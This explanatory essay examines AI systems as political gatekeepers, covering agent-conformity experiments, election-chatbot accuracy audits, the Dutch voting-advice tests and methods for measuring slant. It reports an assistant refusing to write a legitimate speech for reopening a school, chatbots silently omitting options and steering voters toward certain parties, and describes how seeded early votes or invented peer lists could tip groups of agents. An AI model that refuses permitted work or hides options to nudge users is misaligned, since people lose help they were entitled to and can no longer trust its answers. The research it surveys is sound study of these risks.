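In the final experiment, 746 people tried the process. They rated their satisfaction at 6.9 out of 10 when an agent spoke for them, 7.6 when they joined the agents' discussion in person, and 6.1 when one AI system interviewed them and wrote the policy alone. Participants with less cooperative agents more strongly preferred being represented by an agent to speaking for themselves. People therefore have some reason to choose less cooperative agents, which also give them more than an equal share of influence. About 80% said they were moderately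 or extremely worried that somebody could manipulate such a system.

### Agents that follow the majority

A counter-frame also has to survive when most of the other agents reject it. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, measured how readily models go along with a majority. In the main experiments, each group had 50 agents running on the same model, and every agent held one of two opinions, such as supporting or opposing immigration. At each step, one agent saw a list of the others' opinions and replied with the one it wanted to support. Agents had no memory and gave no reasons.

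For nearly all of the nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, one formula described the chance that an agent would choose opinion A:

P = ½ × (1 + tanh(β × (m + h)))

Here m is the balance of opinion in the group, from −1 (everyone supports B) to 1 (everyone supports A). h is the model's own leaning, which is positive if the model favours A, and β is how strongly the model follows the majority. The function tanh rises in an S shape from −1 to 1.

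An agent whose model has β = 2 and a slight leaning towards A (h = 0.1) chooses A 60% of the time in an evenly divided group. If nine in ten of the others support B, it chooses A only 6% of the time. The next agent sees much the same list and is about as likely to choose B, so the group settles with more than 95% supporting B, although every member would lean towards A in an evenly divided group.

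Whether such a state lasts depends on both numbers. It requires β to be greater than 1 and the leaning, whichever way it points, to be smaller than

√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) × artanh(√(1 − 1/β))

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. For β = 2 the limit is about 0.27. With a leaning of 0.1 the group stays at B, but with a leaning of 0.4 it drifts back to A.

More than 60% of the opinion pairs fell within the limit for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for a Gemini 2.5 Flash model and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. When the researchers added 35 agents that always supported one side of a question about gender and sex classification to a group of 50, the group switched to the opposite view and didn't switch back after the agents were removed. In some cases, adding agents equal to less than 10% of the group was enough to cause a lasting switch. But groups asked to choose between renewable energy and fossil fuels went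 back to renewables even after the researchers had added 225 agents that supported fossil fuels.

De Marzo and colleagues call the tipped groups misaligned, but this means only that they ended up on the opposite side from the one they choose when they start evenly divided, which isn't necessarily a worse answer. Agents that see only other agents' votes may also have good reason to follow them. Real agents would usually exchange arguments, which might stop them from following the majority. The experiment also didn't mix models from different developers, which is the case that matters most for competition.

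Still, it shows how a counter-frame could fail among AI agents even if several of them raise it. The outcome depended on which side already had more agents, so someone who wanted to steer a group could focus on its first few votes. The researchers add that an invented list of peers could mislead a single agent, so an outsider might not need to place any agents in the group.

### AI systems built to disagree

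Developers can build AI systems to supply the missing frame. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, 96 people in South Korea worked in groups of four, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The groups decided whom to promote or which contractor to hire. The instructions led seniors to prefer a safe choice and juniors a bolder one, and the researchers told juniors that their pay depended on the seniors' evaluation.

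In some sessions, GPT-4o identified the majority view and posted a gentle challenge to it every eight messages. In others, the junior could also send GPT-4o private objections, which it reworded and posted as its own. The seniors didn't know about this channel, so they couldn't tell whether an objection came from GPT-4o or the junior.

The challenges on their own made the atmosphere more flexible and the juniors more satisfied. With the private channel, juniors participated more but felt less safe and less satisfied. Overall, groups chose what the seniors preferred about 80% of the time. This was a hard test because the seniors had three of the four voices and controlled the reward, so the result doesn't show that dissent from an AI system never changes a decision.

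The design is attractive because the system opposes whatever view is winning. It doesn't need to know which side is right, and a developer can't easily use it to help one side in every meeting. But it worked with a fixed list of three, so it could question the favourite without adding a fourth option. The private channel is also a risk, because a system that can post a junior's objection under its own name could post an outsider's the same way, and the group couldn't tell them apart.

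Asking one model to argue every side may not produce real opposition either. Anthis and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which agents assigned different political positions drifted towards the model's own leanings as they debated.

### Where competition corrects steering and where it fails

Competing frames are most likely to cancel an AI system's influence on questions the public already debates. On abortion or immigration, both sides have strong frames and organisations to spread them, and many voters have heard both. An AI system that leans one way in such a debate will probably have a limited effect, unless it delivers the last message before people choose or controls most of what they read.

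Counter-framing is much less likely to work when opponents can't see the steering, because they can't answer a description they have never read. A clerk's exchange with her AI assistant about a ballot is private, and so is a manager's request for a summary before a board meeting. Residents see the ballot only after the assistant has influenced it.

A single supplier causes a different problem, because it can weaken one side of a debate that looks open, as happened when the assistant wouldn't write a speech for reopening the school. The budget experiment suggests that even modest differences between models would matter.

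Consulting several suppliers protects people only to the extent that the systems make different mistakes. Suppose each assistant leaves the school off the list 30% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, two assistants will both omit it 9% of the time, and three will all omit it less than 3% of the time. But if all three have learned from similar text that a closed school is a site for redevelopment, they will tend to omit it together, and the chance that all three do so could stay close to 30%. The overlap between models suggests that the real figure is between these two, though none of these studies measured the overlap in missing options.

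Omissions are the hardest case. A second assistant that reads only the finished ballot has no more reason than a resident to think of the school. It would do better if the clerk gave it the original comments and asked for its own list before showing it the first assistant's list. Even then, both systems could merge the comments about the school into a vague heading. But the people who wrote those comments know what they asked for, and they could supply the missing option if the clerk circulated the draft ballot before it was final.

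## AI systems compared with human gatekeepers

Gatekeepers, the people and institutions that decide which issues and options reach the public, controlled agendas long before AI systems existed. A clerk, for example, could leave a school off a ballot without any help from AI. How much an AI system adds depends on what it can do that human gatekeepers can't, and on whether anyone can stop it.

| Gatekeeper | What they decide | Who can stop them |
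|---|---|---|
| Committee chair | Which motions come up, and in what order | Members, by amending the agenda or electing someone else |
| Party leader | Which issues the party pushes | Party members, and voters at the next election |
| Drafter of a ballot question | The wording and the number of options | The council or legislature, and in some places a court |
| Editor | Which stories run, and how prominently | The owner, and readers who cancel |
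| Platform owner | Which posts or pages appear first | Regulators, and users who leave |
| AI assistant | Which options, facts and descriptions go into a draft or an answer | The user who checks it, and the company that runs it |

### What news outlets change

Editors are the easiest human gatekeepers to study because they publish their choices. For *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, King, Schneer and White (2017) recruited 48 mostly small American news outlets. Groups of these outlets wrote articles on subjects the researchers had approved and published them on dates the researchers picked at random. Over the following week, Twitter users posted 13,166 more messages on the articles' broad policy area than they otherwise would have, about 63% of a normal day's posts or 9% of a normal week's. In *Study shows even smaller media outlets can have wide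 impact* (2017), a news release about the experiment, King adds that small outlets can also affect the partisan balance of the national conversation.

The experiment measured what people discussed on Twitter, not how they voted. An AI company could raise a subject in all its chatbot's conversations with one instruction, without recruiting anybody. But a chatbot mostly answers what people ask, whereas a newspaper shows readers stories they hadn't thought of. This limit didn't apply to the clerk's assistant, because the clerk had asked it for the list.

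*Where do people get their news?* (Kennedy and Prat, 2019) notes that research on how media affect votes has concentrated on large outlets such as Fox News, the conservative American cable channel, citing DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007) and Martin and Yurukoglu (2017). *Media Power* (Prat, 2015), a draft paper, reviews some of this work. DellaVigna and Kaplan found that the arrival of Fox News significantly affected voting patterns, and a study of the Russian channel NTV found an even stronger effect. But a study of American newspapers from 1869 to 2004 ruled out even moderate effects on parties' vote shares when partisan papers opened or closed.

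Owners also differ in how much they interfere. Researchers found that who owned a US newspaper had no significant effect on its slant, but Italian state television suddenly changed its coverage when Silvio Berlusconi came to power. A company's ability to slant its AI system is therefore weak evidence that it does so.

### An index of media power

*Media Power* (Prat, 2018) presents an index that gives an upper limit for this kind of influence. The paper defines an outlet's power as its ability to induce voters to make choices they wouldn't make if reporting were unbiased. The index is calculated from attention share. If a voter follows only one news source, that source has all of her attention; if she follows three, each has a third. A source's attention share, a, is the average of these fractions over all voters.

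Suppose candidate B would get a share s of the votes if all news were unbiased, and an owner wants candidate A to win. In the worst case, the owner wins over a share of the electorate equal to its attention share, so B is left with (1 − a) × s. The owner's power is the largest lead it can erase, which means finding the s that leaves B with exactly half the votes:

(1 − a) × s = 1/2

B's lead was s − (1 − s), or 2s − 1, which gives

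power = a / (1 − a)

Kennedy and Prat illustrate this with an invented country in which two television channels each reach a third of the voters. The first channel's viewers follow nothing else, so its attention share is a third and it could turn a 75–25 defeat into a tie. The second channel's viewers all read a newspaper as well, so its attention share is a sixth and it could turn at most a 60–40 defeat into a tie. Both channels would have the same ordinary ratings.

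The formula assumes that everyone takes the news at face value. If only a share ν of voters is naive in this way, and the others see through the slant or switch to another source, the index becomes

power = νa / (1 − νa)

Kennedy and Prat applied the index to a 2017 survey of more than 72,000 people in 36 countries. In the average country, the most powerful organisation had an attention share of about 12%. The BBC had 34%, so by the first formula it could overturn a lead of about 52 points, though this is not a realistic forecast. In Prat's 2015 draft, one of the simpler versions of the model implies that News Corp, the owner of Fox News, could have overturned a 22-point lead in 2012. When he calibrated the model to DellaVigna and Kaplan's estimates and the newspaper studies, it implied that 91% of voters were immune to manipulation, but that News Corp still had a 9% chance of swinging a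 presidential election.

This table applies the index to a hypothetical company whose AI assistant is one of many sources of political news in a country. All the numbers are invented.

| Voters | Where they get political news | Assistant's share of their attention | Contribution to attention share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | The assistant only | 1 | 10% |
| 30% | The assistant, a television channel and a newspaper | 1/3 | 10% |
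| 60% | Other sources | 0 | 0% |

The assistant reaches 40% of voters, but its attention share is 20%. If every voter were naive, the company could overturn a 25-point lead. If the newspaper also writes its stories with this company's model and the editors change little, the company supplies two of the three sources that the middle group follows, and its attention share rises to 30%.

| Share of voters who are naive | Lead the company could overturn, assistant only | The same, if the newspaper also uses its model |
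|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25 points | 43 points |
| 25% | 5.3 points | 8.1 points |
| 9% | 1.8 points | 2.8 points |

The last row uses the naive share from Prat's calibration, which comes from older media and may not suit chatbots. A survey of where people get their news would put the company in the first column, because readers wouldn't know which model had helped write the paper. Kennedy and Prat handle a similar problem by combining sources with the same owner, but a supplier wouldn't appear in ownership records.

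The index describes a contest between two candidates, so it can't measure a company's power over which options get onto a ballot. But the mechanism behind it is close to agenda control. In Prat's model, the owner receives many news items about the candidates and, without having to invent any, reports only those that favour A, relying on voters not knowing what it left out. Prat notes that the owner's power would be lower if voters could see how many items it had reported. The model also assumes that nobody switches away and that no rival outlet favours the other candidate, so the real figure would normally be lower.

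### Chatbots beside search engines and newsrooms

Stefan Geiß, of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, compared chatbots with search engines and news websites on which issues, candidates and parties they emphasised during Norway's 2025 election campaign. When he used conventional questions, the emphasis on issues and candidates was very similar in all three. The chatbots differed mainly in giving roughly equal attention to every major party, whereas the news media concentrated on the large ones.

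Giving parties equal coverage also changes the agenda, even though it may sound neutral. If a chatbot divides its coverage evenly among eight parties, one with 5% of the vote gets two and a half times the coverage it would get in proportion to its vote.

When a question included personal details such as the user's occupation or ideology, the chatbots shifted their emphasis to issues and parties specific to that question. Geiß also ran a small survey of voters and concluded that chatbots had little impact on the campaign, because few people used them and most who did asked conventional questions. He warns that users and chatbots could together create an entry point into "self-reinforcing spirals of partisan selectivity".

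*Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (Damião, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of four search engines and two AI systems, Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT, before the 2024 European Parliament and US presidential elections. Automated users asked neutral questions such as "Who should I vote for". The audit covers nearly 4,360 pages of search results but only 205 answers from the AI systems.

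In Europe, the search engines mentioned far-right parties and politicians more often than polls, past results or news coverage would predict. Yahoo and DuckDuckGo mentioned them more than all other political families combined. ChatGPT also mentioned the radical right more than any other family. When the researchers asked about the most important issues in the US election, 83% of the issues in Google's results mattered more to Republicans than to Democrats, or 62% when the researchers left out the economy. The other three search engines were fairly balanced. The AI systems were more balanced than Google, though issues that mattered much more to Republicans came up almost twice as often as those that mattered much more to Democrats.

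This suggests that the AI systems were no worse as gatekeepers than the search engines people already used. But 77 answers are too few for a precise comparison in the United States, and both systems have changed since 2024. Copilot, which could search the web, gave a mix of issues much like that of Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Together with the Norwegian result, this suggests that chatbots mostly pass on an agenda set by editors and search engines.

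That would leave human gatekeepers in charge of ordinary questions, at least for now. Whether people absorb the agenda they receive is a separate question, which the Dutch study *Hey Google, What is in the News?* (2025) tried to answer with little success. It followed 352 people for seven days in October 2021. The main source of news was Google Assistant for 112 of them, Facebook for 126, and the website of the public broadcaster NOS for 114. Each day they listed the five most important issues in the country and in the news.

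*Hey Google, What is in the News?* compared the issues named by people who got their news from Google Assistant, NOS or Facebook. The researchers expected Google Assistant users to name a more varied set of issues than NOS users and a less varied set than Facebook users. The results didn't support this or their other hypotheses. Google Assistant users were the least likely to name the issues that other people named. The participants had chosen their own sources, so the difference may come from the kind of person who gets news from a smart speaker. The assistant also read out items from news organisations and wasn't a chatbot of today's kind. The finding is a hint that news through an assistant gives people less of a common agenda, which is the opposite of what anyone trying to put one issue in everybody's mind would want.

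### Chatbots in the 2026 midterms

Many more people now ask AI systems about politics. About half of American adults use chatbots, and 42% of those users search for information with them, according to a 2026 Pew survey quoted in NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). That is about one adult in five. AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny* reports a higher figure from a National Conference on Citizenship survey, in which two in five Americans said they had used AI tools to look for election information. That survey's question may have covered the summaries that search engines show automatically. In Britain the share is about one in five, according to XYZ's *When chatbots become political advisers*, which doesn't name its survey.

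None of these surveys gives an attention share, because they don't show what else the same people read or watch. Chatbots may matter most in minor races. Several voters told NPR that they rely on chatbots for these races, where news coverage is thin (*People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote*, NPR, 2026). One of them, Adam Johnson of West Virginia, spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT, which began by listing the races. When he asked about immigration, it described the sitting senator's record in some detail and told him that her challenger had published less on the subject. ChatGPT seems to have been candid about the gap, but he still heard more about one candidate than the other.

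Several groups tested the accuracy of chatbots in the weeks before the vote on 3 November. In October, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good put voters' questions to seven of them. Of the answers about how to vote, 13.9% were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example about a deadline. Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. NPR reports that Claude was wrong or out of date on one voting question in three, Copilot on one in four and ChatGPT on one in ten. Anthropic, which makes Claude, replied that some safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers used its programming interface for some of the tests. The nonprofit said it had compared answers obtained with and without the interface and found similar results.

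Forum AI, a company that evaluates models, found at least one factual error in almost 40% of answers to election questions, while the nonprofit found a clear error in 5.1%. The two probably asked different questions and counted different things as errors, so the gap is little help in judging which chatbots are reliable. AFP reports a more encouraging result from the Brennan Center for Justice, which found that leading chatbots kept rejecting common election conspiracy theories even when users repeatedly pushed back.

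A wrong deadline counts as steering only if it hurts one side more than the other. A test by NPR came closer to agenda control. Its reporters posed as a liberal, an independent and a conservative voter in New York and asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All five declined at first. When the reporters said they were in a hurry and wanted a quick list, all but Google's Gemini named candidates who matched the voter's stated views. Claude's list for the liberal voter had one candidate for each race.

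The voter had asked for the shorter list and supplied the criterion, but the chatbot selected which candidate counted as the most left-leaning, and its answer left out the others. Parties and newspapers do much the same when they print slates of recommended candidates, except that everybody can read a newspaper's slate.

### Where an AI system has more power, and where less

A committee chair has formal authority over the order of votes, and members may need a majority to overrule her. An AI system's draft binds nobody until someone adopts it, and the clerk could have added the school by hand. Many people also distrust these systems. In the National Conference on Citizenship survey, 60% trusted them only a little or not at all to be unbiased about candidates. But plenty of people consult sources they say they distrust, and the clerk adopted the assistant's list because she was short of time,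 not because she thought the assistant was impartial.

The largest broadcasters had more reach than AI systems when Kennedy and Prat did their survey. Around 80% of people watched television news in 2017, and 72 of the 88 organisations that ranked among the top three in some country were mainly broadcasters. Those figures predate chatbots, which have probably taken some of that attention since. In the persuasion experiments, a conversation could change someone's views more than a paragraph could, so a chatbot might need a smaller audience to have the same effect.

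A newspaper that secretly favours one side has to print the same slant for everyone, including readers it will annoy, whereas an AI assistant could tailor its slant to each user, for example by telling one resident about the cost of repairs and another about the traffic. However, most personalisation today seems to follow the user's wishes. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot might select things that push people further in the direction they were already leaning. If the assistant gives liberals a liberal list and conservatives a conservative one, the two effects largely cancel out in the overall result. A developer who wanted one side to win would have to override the assistant's tendency to agree with users, and would lose some of the product's appeal.

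A clerk drafts ballots for one town, which limits the damage a biased clerk can do. The same AI assistant may work for hundreds of councils, the newspapers that report on them, and the residents who write to them. News agencies are the nearest human precedent, since many papers print the same agency report, but agencies don't also draft the councils' options.

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Measuring and Protecting Media Plurality in the Digital Age*, Prat describes a politician trying to suppress a damaging story. The politician has to compensate each outlet for the revenue and prestige it loses by giving up the scoop. If a scoop is worth 1 million to each outlet, silencing ten independent outlets costs 10 million. If all ten rely on one company's model to find and summarise stories, a single deal with that company might achieve part of the same result, but only to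 the extent that reporters have stopped looking for stories themselves.

Prat supports the argument with cross-country figures. Leaders stay in office about five years on average where the top five newspapers control less than 75% of the audience, and over ten years where those newspapers control more. The figures fit the theory, but long-serving leaders can also use their time in office to bring the press under a few friendly owners.

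An AI system is harder to hold to account because its exchanges with users are private. Anyone can record a Fox News broadcast, but to find out what search engines and chatbots were showing people, Damião and colleagues had to build automated users that typed, clicked and scrolled. They ran 25 of these across five countries for the European election alone. Innovating for the Public Good also automated its questions, and Anthropic could then object that ordinary users might have seen something different. A company can make that objection as long as it holds the only full record of what its system has told people.

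It can also be unclear which company to blame for an AI system's answer. *The Algorithmic Hand* (Küsters, 2025) describes an experiment in which DeepSeek's R1 model was asked whether Taiwan is a nation state. The model gave a nuanced answer when run on a laptop, a vaguer one through DeepSeek's own app, and an evasive one through another company's service. Küsters attributes the differences to filters and instructions that each company adds and can change at any time.

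Human gatekeepers have also escaped scrutiny. In Peru, Alberto Fujimori's security chief paid most of the country's television networks and newspapers for favourable coverage, as his own detailed records proved. But most democracies have rules against one owner controlling too much of the press. When 21st Century Fox tried to buy the British broadcaster Sky in 2017, Prat writes, the deal posed no risk to consumers' welfare but was blocked over concerns about the plurality of news. Those rules apply to owners of news outlets, but not to suppliers of the software that drafts a council's options.

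For now, AI companies mostly set their own rules. Before the midterms, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published policies on how their chatbots should handle election questions. SpaceX, which runs Grok, and Microsoft published none, and Meta's policy didn't cover its chatbot, according to NPR. OpenAI promises in its policy that ChatGPT won't hide relevant facts or viewpoints to nudge users in a particular direction. Keeping that promise would rule out the omission on the town's ballot, if OpenAI treated a clerk's list as covered by an election policy.

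People can leave a chatbot more easily than most gatekeepers. Switching to a rival takes a minute, while a resident who dislikes the committee chair may have to wait years for an election. But people may not switch even when it is easy. Prat's draft notes that when Berlusconi's government changed the tone of state television, only a minority of viewers moved to another channel, even though viewers could see the broadcasts for themselves. Someone whose chatbot gets one voting question in three wrong has no obvious sign that another would do better.

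The residents also had no part in choosing the clerk's AI assistant. Changing the chatbot on their own phones won't affect the next ballot paper, so if they want the clerk to use a different system, or none, they have to persuade the council.

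## How to measure slant when there is no neutral baseline

To persuade the council to drop the clerk's AI assistant, the residents would have to show that its lists are slanted. The council could fairly ask what an unslanted list would look like, and nobody has one to compare against. The clerk had several hundred comments and room for a few lines, so anyone who wrote the list would have left things out and put something at the top. Even if she had printed every comment in full, she would have had to choose the order.

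To measure slant, an auditor has to compare an answer with something else. Without a neutral version, the auditor can use several substitutes, each of which relies on an assumption about what a fair answer would be.

| Comparison | What it assumes | Where it fails | Does it catch a missing option? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original text | The source is a fair picture | The source may be lopsided, and some questions have no source | Yes, by counting |
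| Mirrored requests from opposing sides | Both sides deserve equal treatment | The facts may favour one side, or there may be more than two | Only if the tester asks about it |
| An outside distribution, such as polls or seats | That distribution is the right target | Different distributions give different verdicts | Yes, if the distribution includes it |
| Ratings by people on both sides | Readers can see slant | Accurate answers can look slanted | Rarely |
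| Other models or human writers | The others don't share the slant | They may have learned from the same texts | Not if they all omit it |
| The same case with the beneficiary swapped | The two versions are otherwise equivalent | Truly equivalent versions are hard to write | Yes |

### The original text

The text-editing experiment could compare each edited post with the original, because an editor's job is to keep the meaning. A summary also has a source but must omit most of it, so the auditor needs a rule for what the summary should include.

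Suppose the clerk received 300 comments, of which 120 asked for the school to reopen, 80 wanted offices, 60 wanted a sale and 40 wanted a park. If the three most popular options belong on the ballot, the assistant should have left out the park. But if 90 of the school comments were copies of a letter circulated by a parents' group, an assistant that counts identical letters once would find only 31 comments for the school and leave that out instead. Counting every comment and counting identical letters once are both defensible. The council can therefore use the comments to show that an option is missing, but it has to decide whether that option belonged on the ballot, preferably before it sees the assistant's list.

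Some designers avoid part of this problem by showing users where information is missing. *Fact check* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2025) describes Wahl.Chat, a chatbot that Michel Schimpf and other researchers launched before Germany's federal election of February 2025. It relies on party manifestos and tells the user when a manifesto doesn't address a question. Schimpf conceded that a determined user can still nudge it in a biased direction.

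### Outside distributions

When someone asks a chatbot about an election in general, there is no source text to compare the answer with. Auditors can instead compare it with polls, past results, seats in parliament or news coverage, and the choice affects how much slant they find. In an audit of search engines and chatbots before the 2024 European elections, Damião and colleagues found that the radical right's share of mentions on Google was 30 percentage points above its share in the polls and 32 points above its share of the previous vote. It was 17 points above its share of media coverage, which already gave these parties more attention than their support would suggest.

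For Google, the choice of baseline changed the size of the slant, but for ChatGPT it determined whether there was a slant at all. ChatGPT mentioned the radical right more than polls or past election results would predict, but not more than the media did. So whether it was slanted depends on whether a chatbot should reflect voters or the news.

Each of these baselines has a flaw. Past election results make a system look slanted when it is keeping up with a change in opinion. In the United States, Google appeared to favour the Republicans relative to the 2020 vote, but the Republicans went on to win in 2024. News coverage may contain the slant the auditor is looking for. Search results can also influence the page-visit figures used to judge them, since people may visit a party's pages because a search engine showed those pages. The audit also did not separate favourable mentions from unfavourable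 ones, so some of the radical right's visibility may have come from critical articles.

An older approach is to compare search engines with one another and look for the one that stands out. It would have detected little slant in Europe, where all four engines leaned the same way.

### The Dutch voting-advice test

In the best worked example, the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, tested four chatbots: ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's Le Chat. It published the results on 21 October 2025, eight days before the Dutch general election.

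The authority started from two established voting aids, StemWijzer and Kieskompas, which ask people for their views on about 30 statements and show which parties agree with them. According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026), it used these statements to build profiles that fitted the different parties, asked each chatbot for the top three parties for each profile, and checked whether the advice matched the party behind the profile. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien give 200 profiles for each party in parliament, while Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) gives 1,500 in total, which would be 100 for each of 15 parties.

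The chatbots put either Geert Wilders's far-right Party for Freedom (PVV) or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first in over 56% of cases, and one chatbot did so in over 80%, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025). Four other parties, including the Christian Democrats (CDA) and the farmers' party BBB, almost never came first, even when a profile exactly matched one of them. The authority called this a vacuum-cleaner effect, with one party drawing in voters on the left and the other drawing in voters on the right.

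Whether 56% is too high depends on the baseline. Torre News' *Dutch regulator issues AI election advice warning* (2025) put the two parties' combined poll share at just over a third. The ballot had 27 parties, 15 of them in parliament. Firstpost's *Don't let AI chatbots tell you how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) reports that the profiles represented the centrist parties evenly, so the table assumes equal numbers of profiles for all 15 parties in parliament.

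| Baseline | Expected share for the two parties | How 56% compares |
|---|---|---|
| Poll share | just over a third | about 1.6 times as high |
| Equal share for each party in parliament | 13% | 4.2 times as high |
| Equal share for each party on the ballot | 7% | 7.6 times as high |
| Share of profiles that matched them | 13% | 4.2 times as high |

The chatbots' bias towards the leading parties was moderate when measured against the polls, and their makers could defend it as a reflection of public opinion. The bias was very large when measured against an equal share of recommendations for every party, but few people would want a chatbot to recommend a party with almost no supporters as often as one that might lead the government.

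The matched profiles give the same 13% baseline as an equal split among the parties in parliament, but only because the authority created the same number of profiles for each party. A chatbot that picked parties at random would pass the equal-split test while giving nearly everybody bad advice. With matched profiles, by contrast, an auditor can check each answer and also work out a minimum number of mistakes from the totals alone. The two parties were the right answer for only 13% of profiles, so at least 43% of all answers recommended one of them to a profile built for another party. For the chatbot that chose them over 80% of the time, the minimum is about 67%.

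The comparison with the polls also understates the chatbots' skew, because the profiles weren't distributed like real voters. Suppose the chatbots correctly matched every profile built for the PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA. Those profiles account for 13 of the 56 percentage points. The other 43 points came from the remaining 87% of profiles, so the chatbots directed about half of those to the two parties. In an electorate where a third of voters supported the two parties, they would get that third plus about half of the rest, or 66% of the recommendations, which is twice their poll share. This estimate assumes that the chatbots misdirect every other party's supporters at the same rate.

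Yet a test for left-wing or right-wing bias might have found almost nothing, because the slant favoured the edges over the centre and averaging left and right would have cancelled out most of it. Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) splits the total into 30% for the PVV and 25% for GroenLinks-PvdA, a difference of five points.

The matched profiles aren't a perfect baseline either. Several Dutch parties hold similar views, so naming a party close to the intended one is a smaller mistake than naming its opponent. Joost van der Burgt, who managed the project, said that chatbots can fail to tell such parties apart and may pick whichever seems a safe choice. A voter might prefer a large party to a small one she agrees with slightly more, but Al Jazeera reported that the authority had asked which parties best matched the profile's policy preferences.

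The profiles also inherit the judgement of the people who wrote the voting aids. They chose the 30 statements, and a party that cares mainly about a thirty-first issue will look less distinctive than it is, but anyone can inspect those choices. Party size didn't fully explain the chatbots' recommendations. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien note that the chatbots recommended JA21, a young right-wing party with comparatively little media coverage, surprisingly often.

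A rough calculation shows how much the mistakes could matter. In a survey of 1,220 Dutch citizens described by de León, Votta and colleagues, one in ten said they were likely to ask an AI tool for advice about candidates, parties or election issues. If all of them asked for advice and followed it, and they resembled the electorate above, about a third of them would switch to one of the two parties. That is about 3% of all votes, or five of the 150 seats in parliament. The real effect would be much smaller, because most people who ask a chatbot for advice don't simply follow it.

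### A party missing from the answers

The authority repeated the exercise before the municipal elections of March 2026, adding Anthropic's Claude. This time it found that the chatbots rarely recommended local parties, which run in a single town. Local parties had won 36% of the vote at the previous municipal elections, but they made up 1% of the first choices that chatbots named, according to ANP's *Chatbots die stemadvies geven, negeren lokale partijen, klaagt AP*.

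The 36% is a crude baseline, because it is a national average and the strength of local parties varies from town to town. But it would have to be wrong by a factor of more than 30 to explain the gap. An outside distribution can therefore expose a large omission even if it is too rough to measure a small slant.

The authority's explanation is that chatbots' training text contains relatively little about local parties. Security.NL's *AP adviseert opnieuw om AI-chatbots niet te gebruiken voor stemadvies* adds that the chatbots could hardly name specific local parties, and that they declined only 7% of requests for advice. Erikson (2026), in *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly*, also attributes the result to missing information. Comparing the chatbots with one another would probably not have exposed the gap, since it affected them as a group.

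### How developers test their own models

AI companies rely mainly on mirrored requests. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair requested the same kind of work from opposing political perspectives, such as an argument for the Democratic approach to health care and one for the Republican approach. Another Claude model graded whether the two answers were equally thorough and helpful, whether they acknowledged the opposing view, and whether the model had refused.

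Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97% of pairs, Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in 66%. Newer models have since replaced all of these. Anthropic was grading its own product against competitors, but it published the method and checked the grader against others. GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5's grades 92% of the time, while human graders agreed with one another 85% of the time. The agreement between models suggests that Anthropic's grader didn't simply favour Claude, but it doesn't show that the grades are right, because two models trained on similar text may overlook the same things.

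Mirrored requests work well for detecting a model that writes a good speech for one side and a weak one for the other, or refuses one of them. The tester doesn't need a view on which side is correct. But equal effort counts as fair even when the evidence favours one side, and the requests cover only the sides the tester thought of. An assistant could pass by writing equally good speeches for the office conversion and the sale, without ever being asked for one about the school.

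The results also apply only to the model as tested. A test of the bare model can't detect an instruction that a company adds later, such as the one that caused most of Grok's slant on the platform X.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in ChatGPT* (October 2025) tested models with about 500 prompts on 100 topics, wording each topic in ways that ranged from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A model scored every answer for five faults: dismissing the user's view, inflaming it, expressing political opinions as its own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors. Emotionally charged prompts produced the most bias, and charged liberal prompts produced more than charged conservative ones.

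OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in ordinary use showed signs of political bias. The percentage would be much higher if it counted only political answers, because most people aren't asking about politics. If one answer in 50 were political, 0.01% of all answers would be 0.5% of the political ones.

OpenAI's criterion for one-sided coverage comes closest to testing for an omission, but a grader can apply it only if it has information about what the answer should have included. This requirement is fairly easy to meet for abortion, because any model can list the main positions. For an empty school in one town, a grader without access to the comments would have no basis for identifying what was left out.

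### What readers perceive

Another way to avoid defining neutrality is to ask the public. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall collected about 180,000 judgements from 10,007 Americans on the answers of 24 models to 30 political questions. Both Democrats and Republicans perceived nearly all the leading models as leaning left. When the researchers prompted the models to be neutral, readers saw less slant, and Republicans became somewhat more interested in using them.

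This evidence is useful because Republicans and Democrats both saw a left-wing slant. If only Republicans had seen it, the finding might have reflected their suspicion of AI companies, but Democrats had no obvious reason to imagine a slant in their own favour. The method can identify an answer that both sides consider fair, which is a practical target for a company that wants customers from both parties.

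Readers' ratings of slant can't establish that an answer is accurate or complete. If most members of one party are mistaken about a fact, a correct answer will look slanted to them, and a company that optimised for their ratings would have to make it vaguer. Readers also rate what they see, so few would notice that an answer had named no local party. Researchers could improve the test by asking people to write down the options they expect before they see the answer. Residents who had attended the earlier meetings would probably list the school.

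Tests that ask a model for its own opinions can also miss slant. Many such studies find that models lean left, yet ChatGPT named Europe's radical right most often in answer to neutral questions. As in the text-editing experiment, a model's stated opinions are a poor guide to its other output. The clerk's assistant might give a balanced reply when asked for its view on reopening the school and still leave the school off the list.

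### Swapping who benefits

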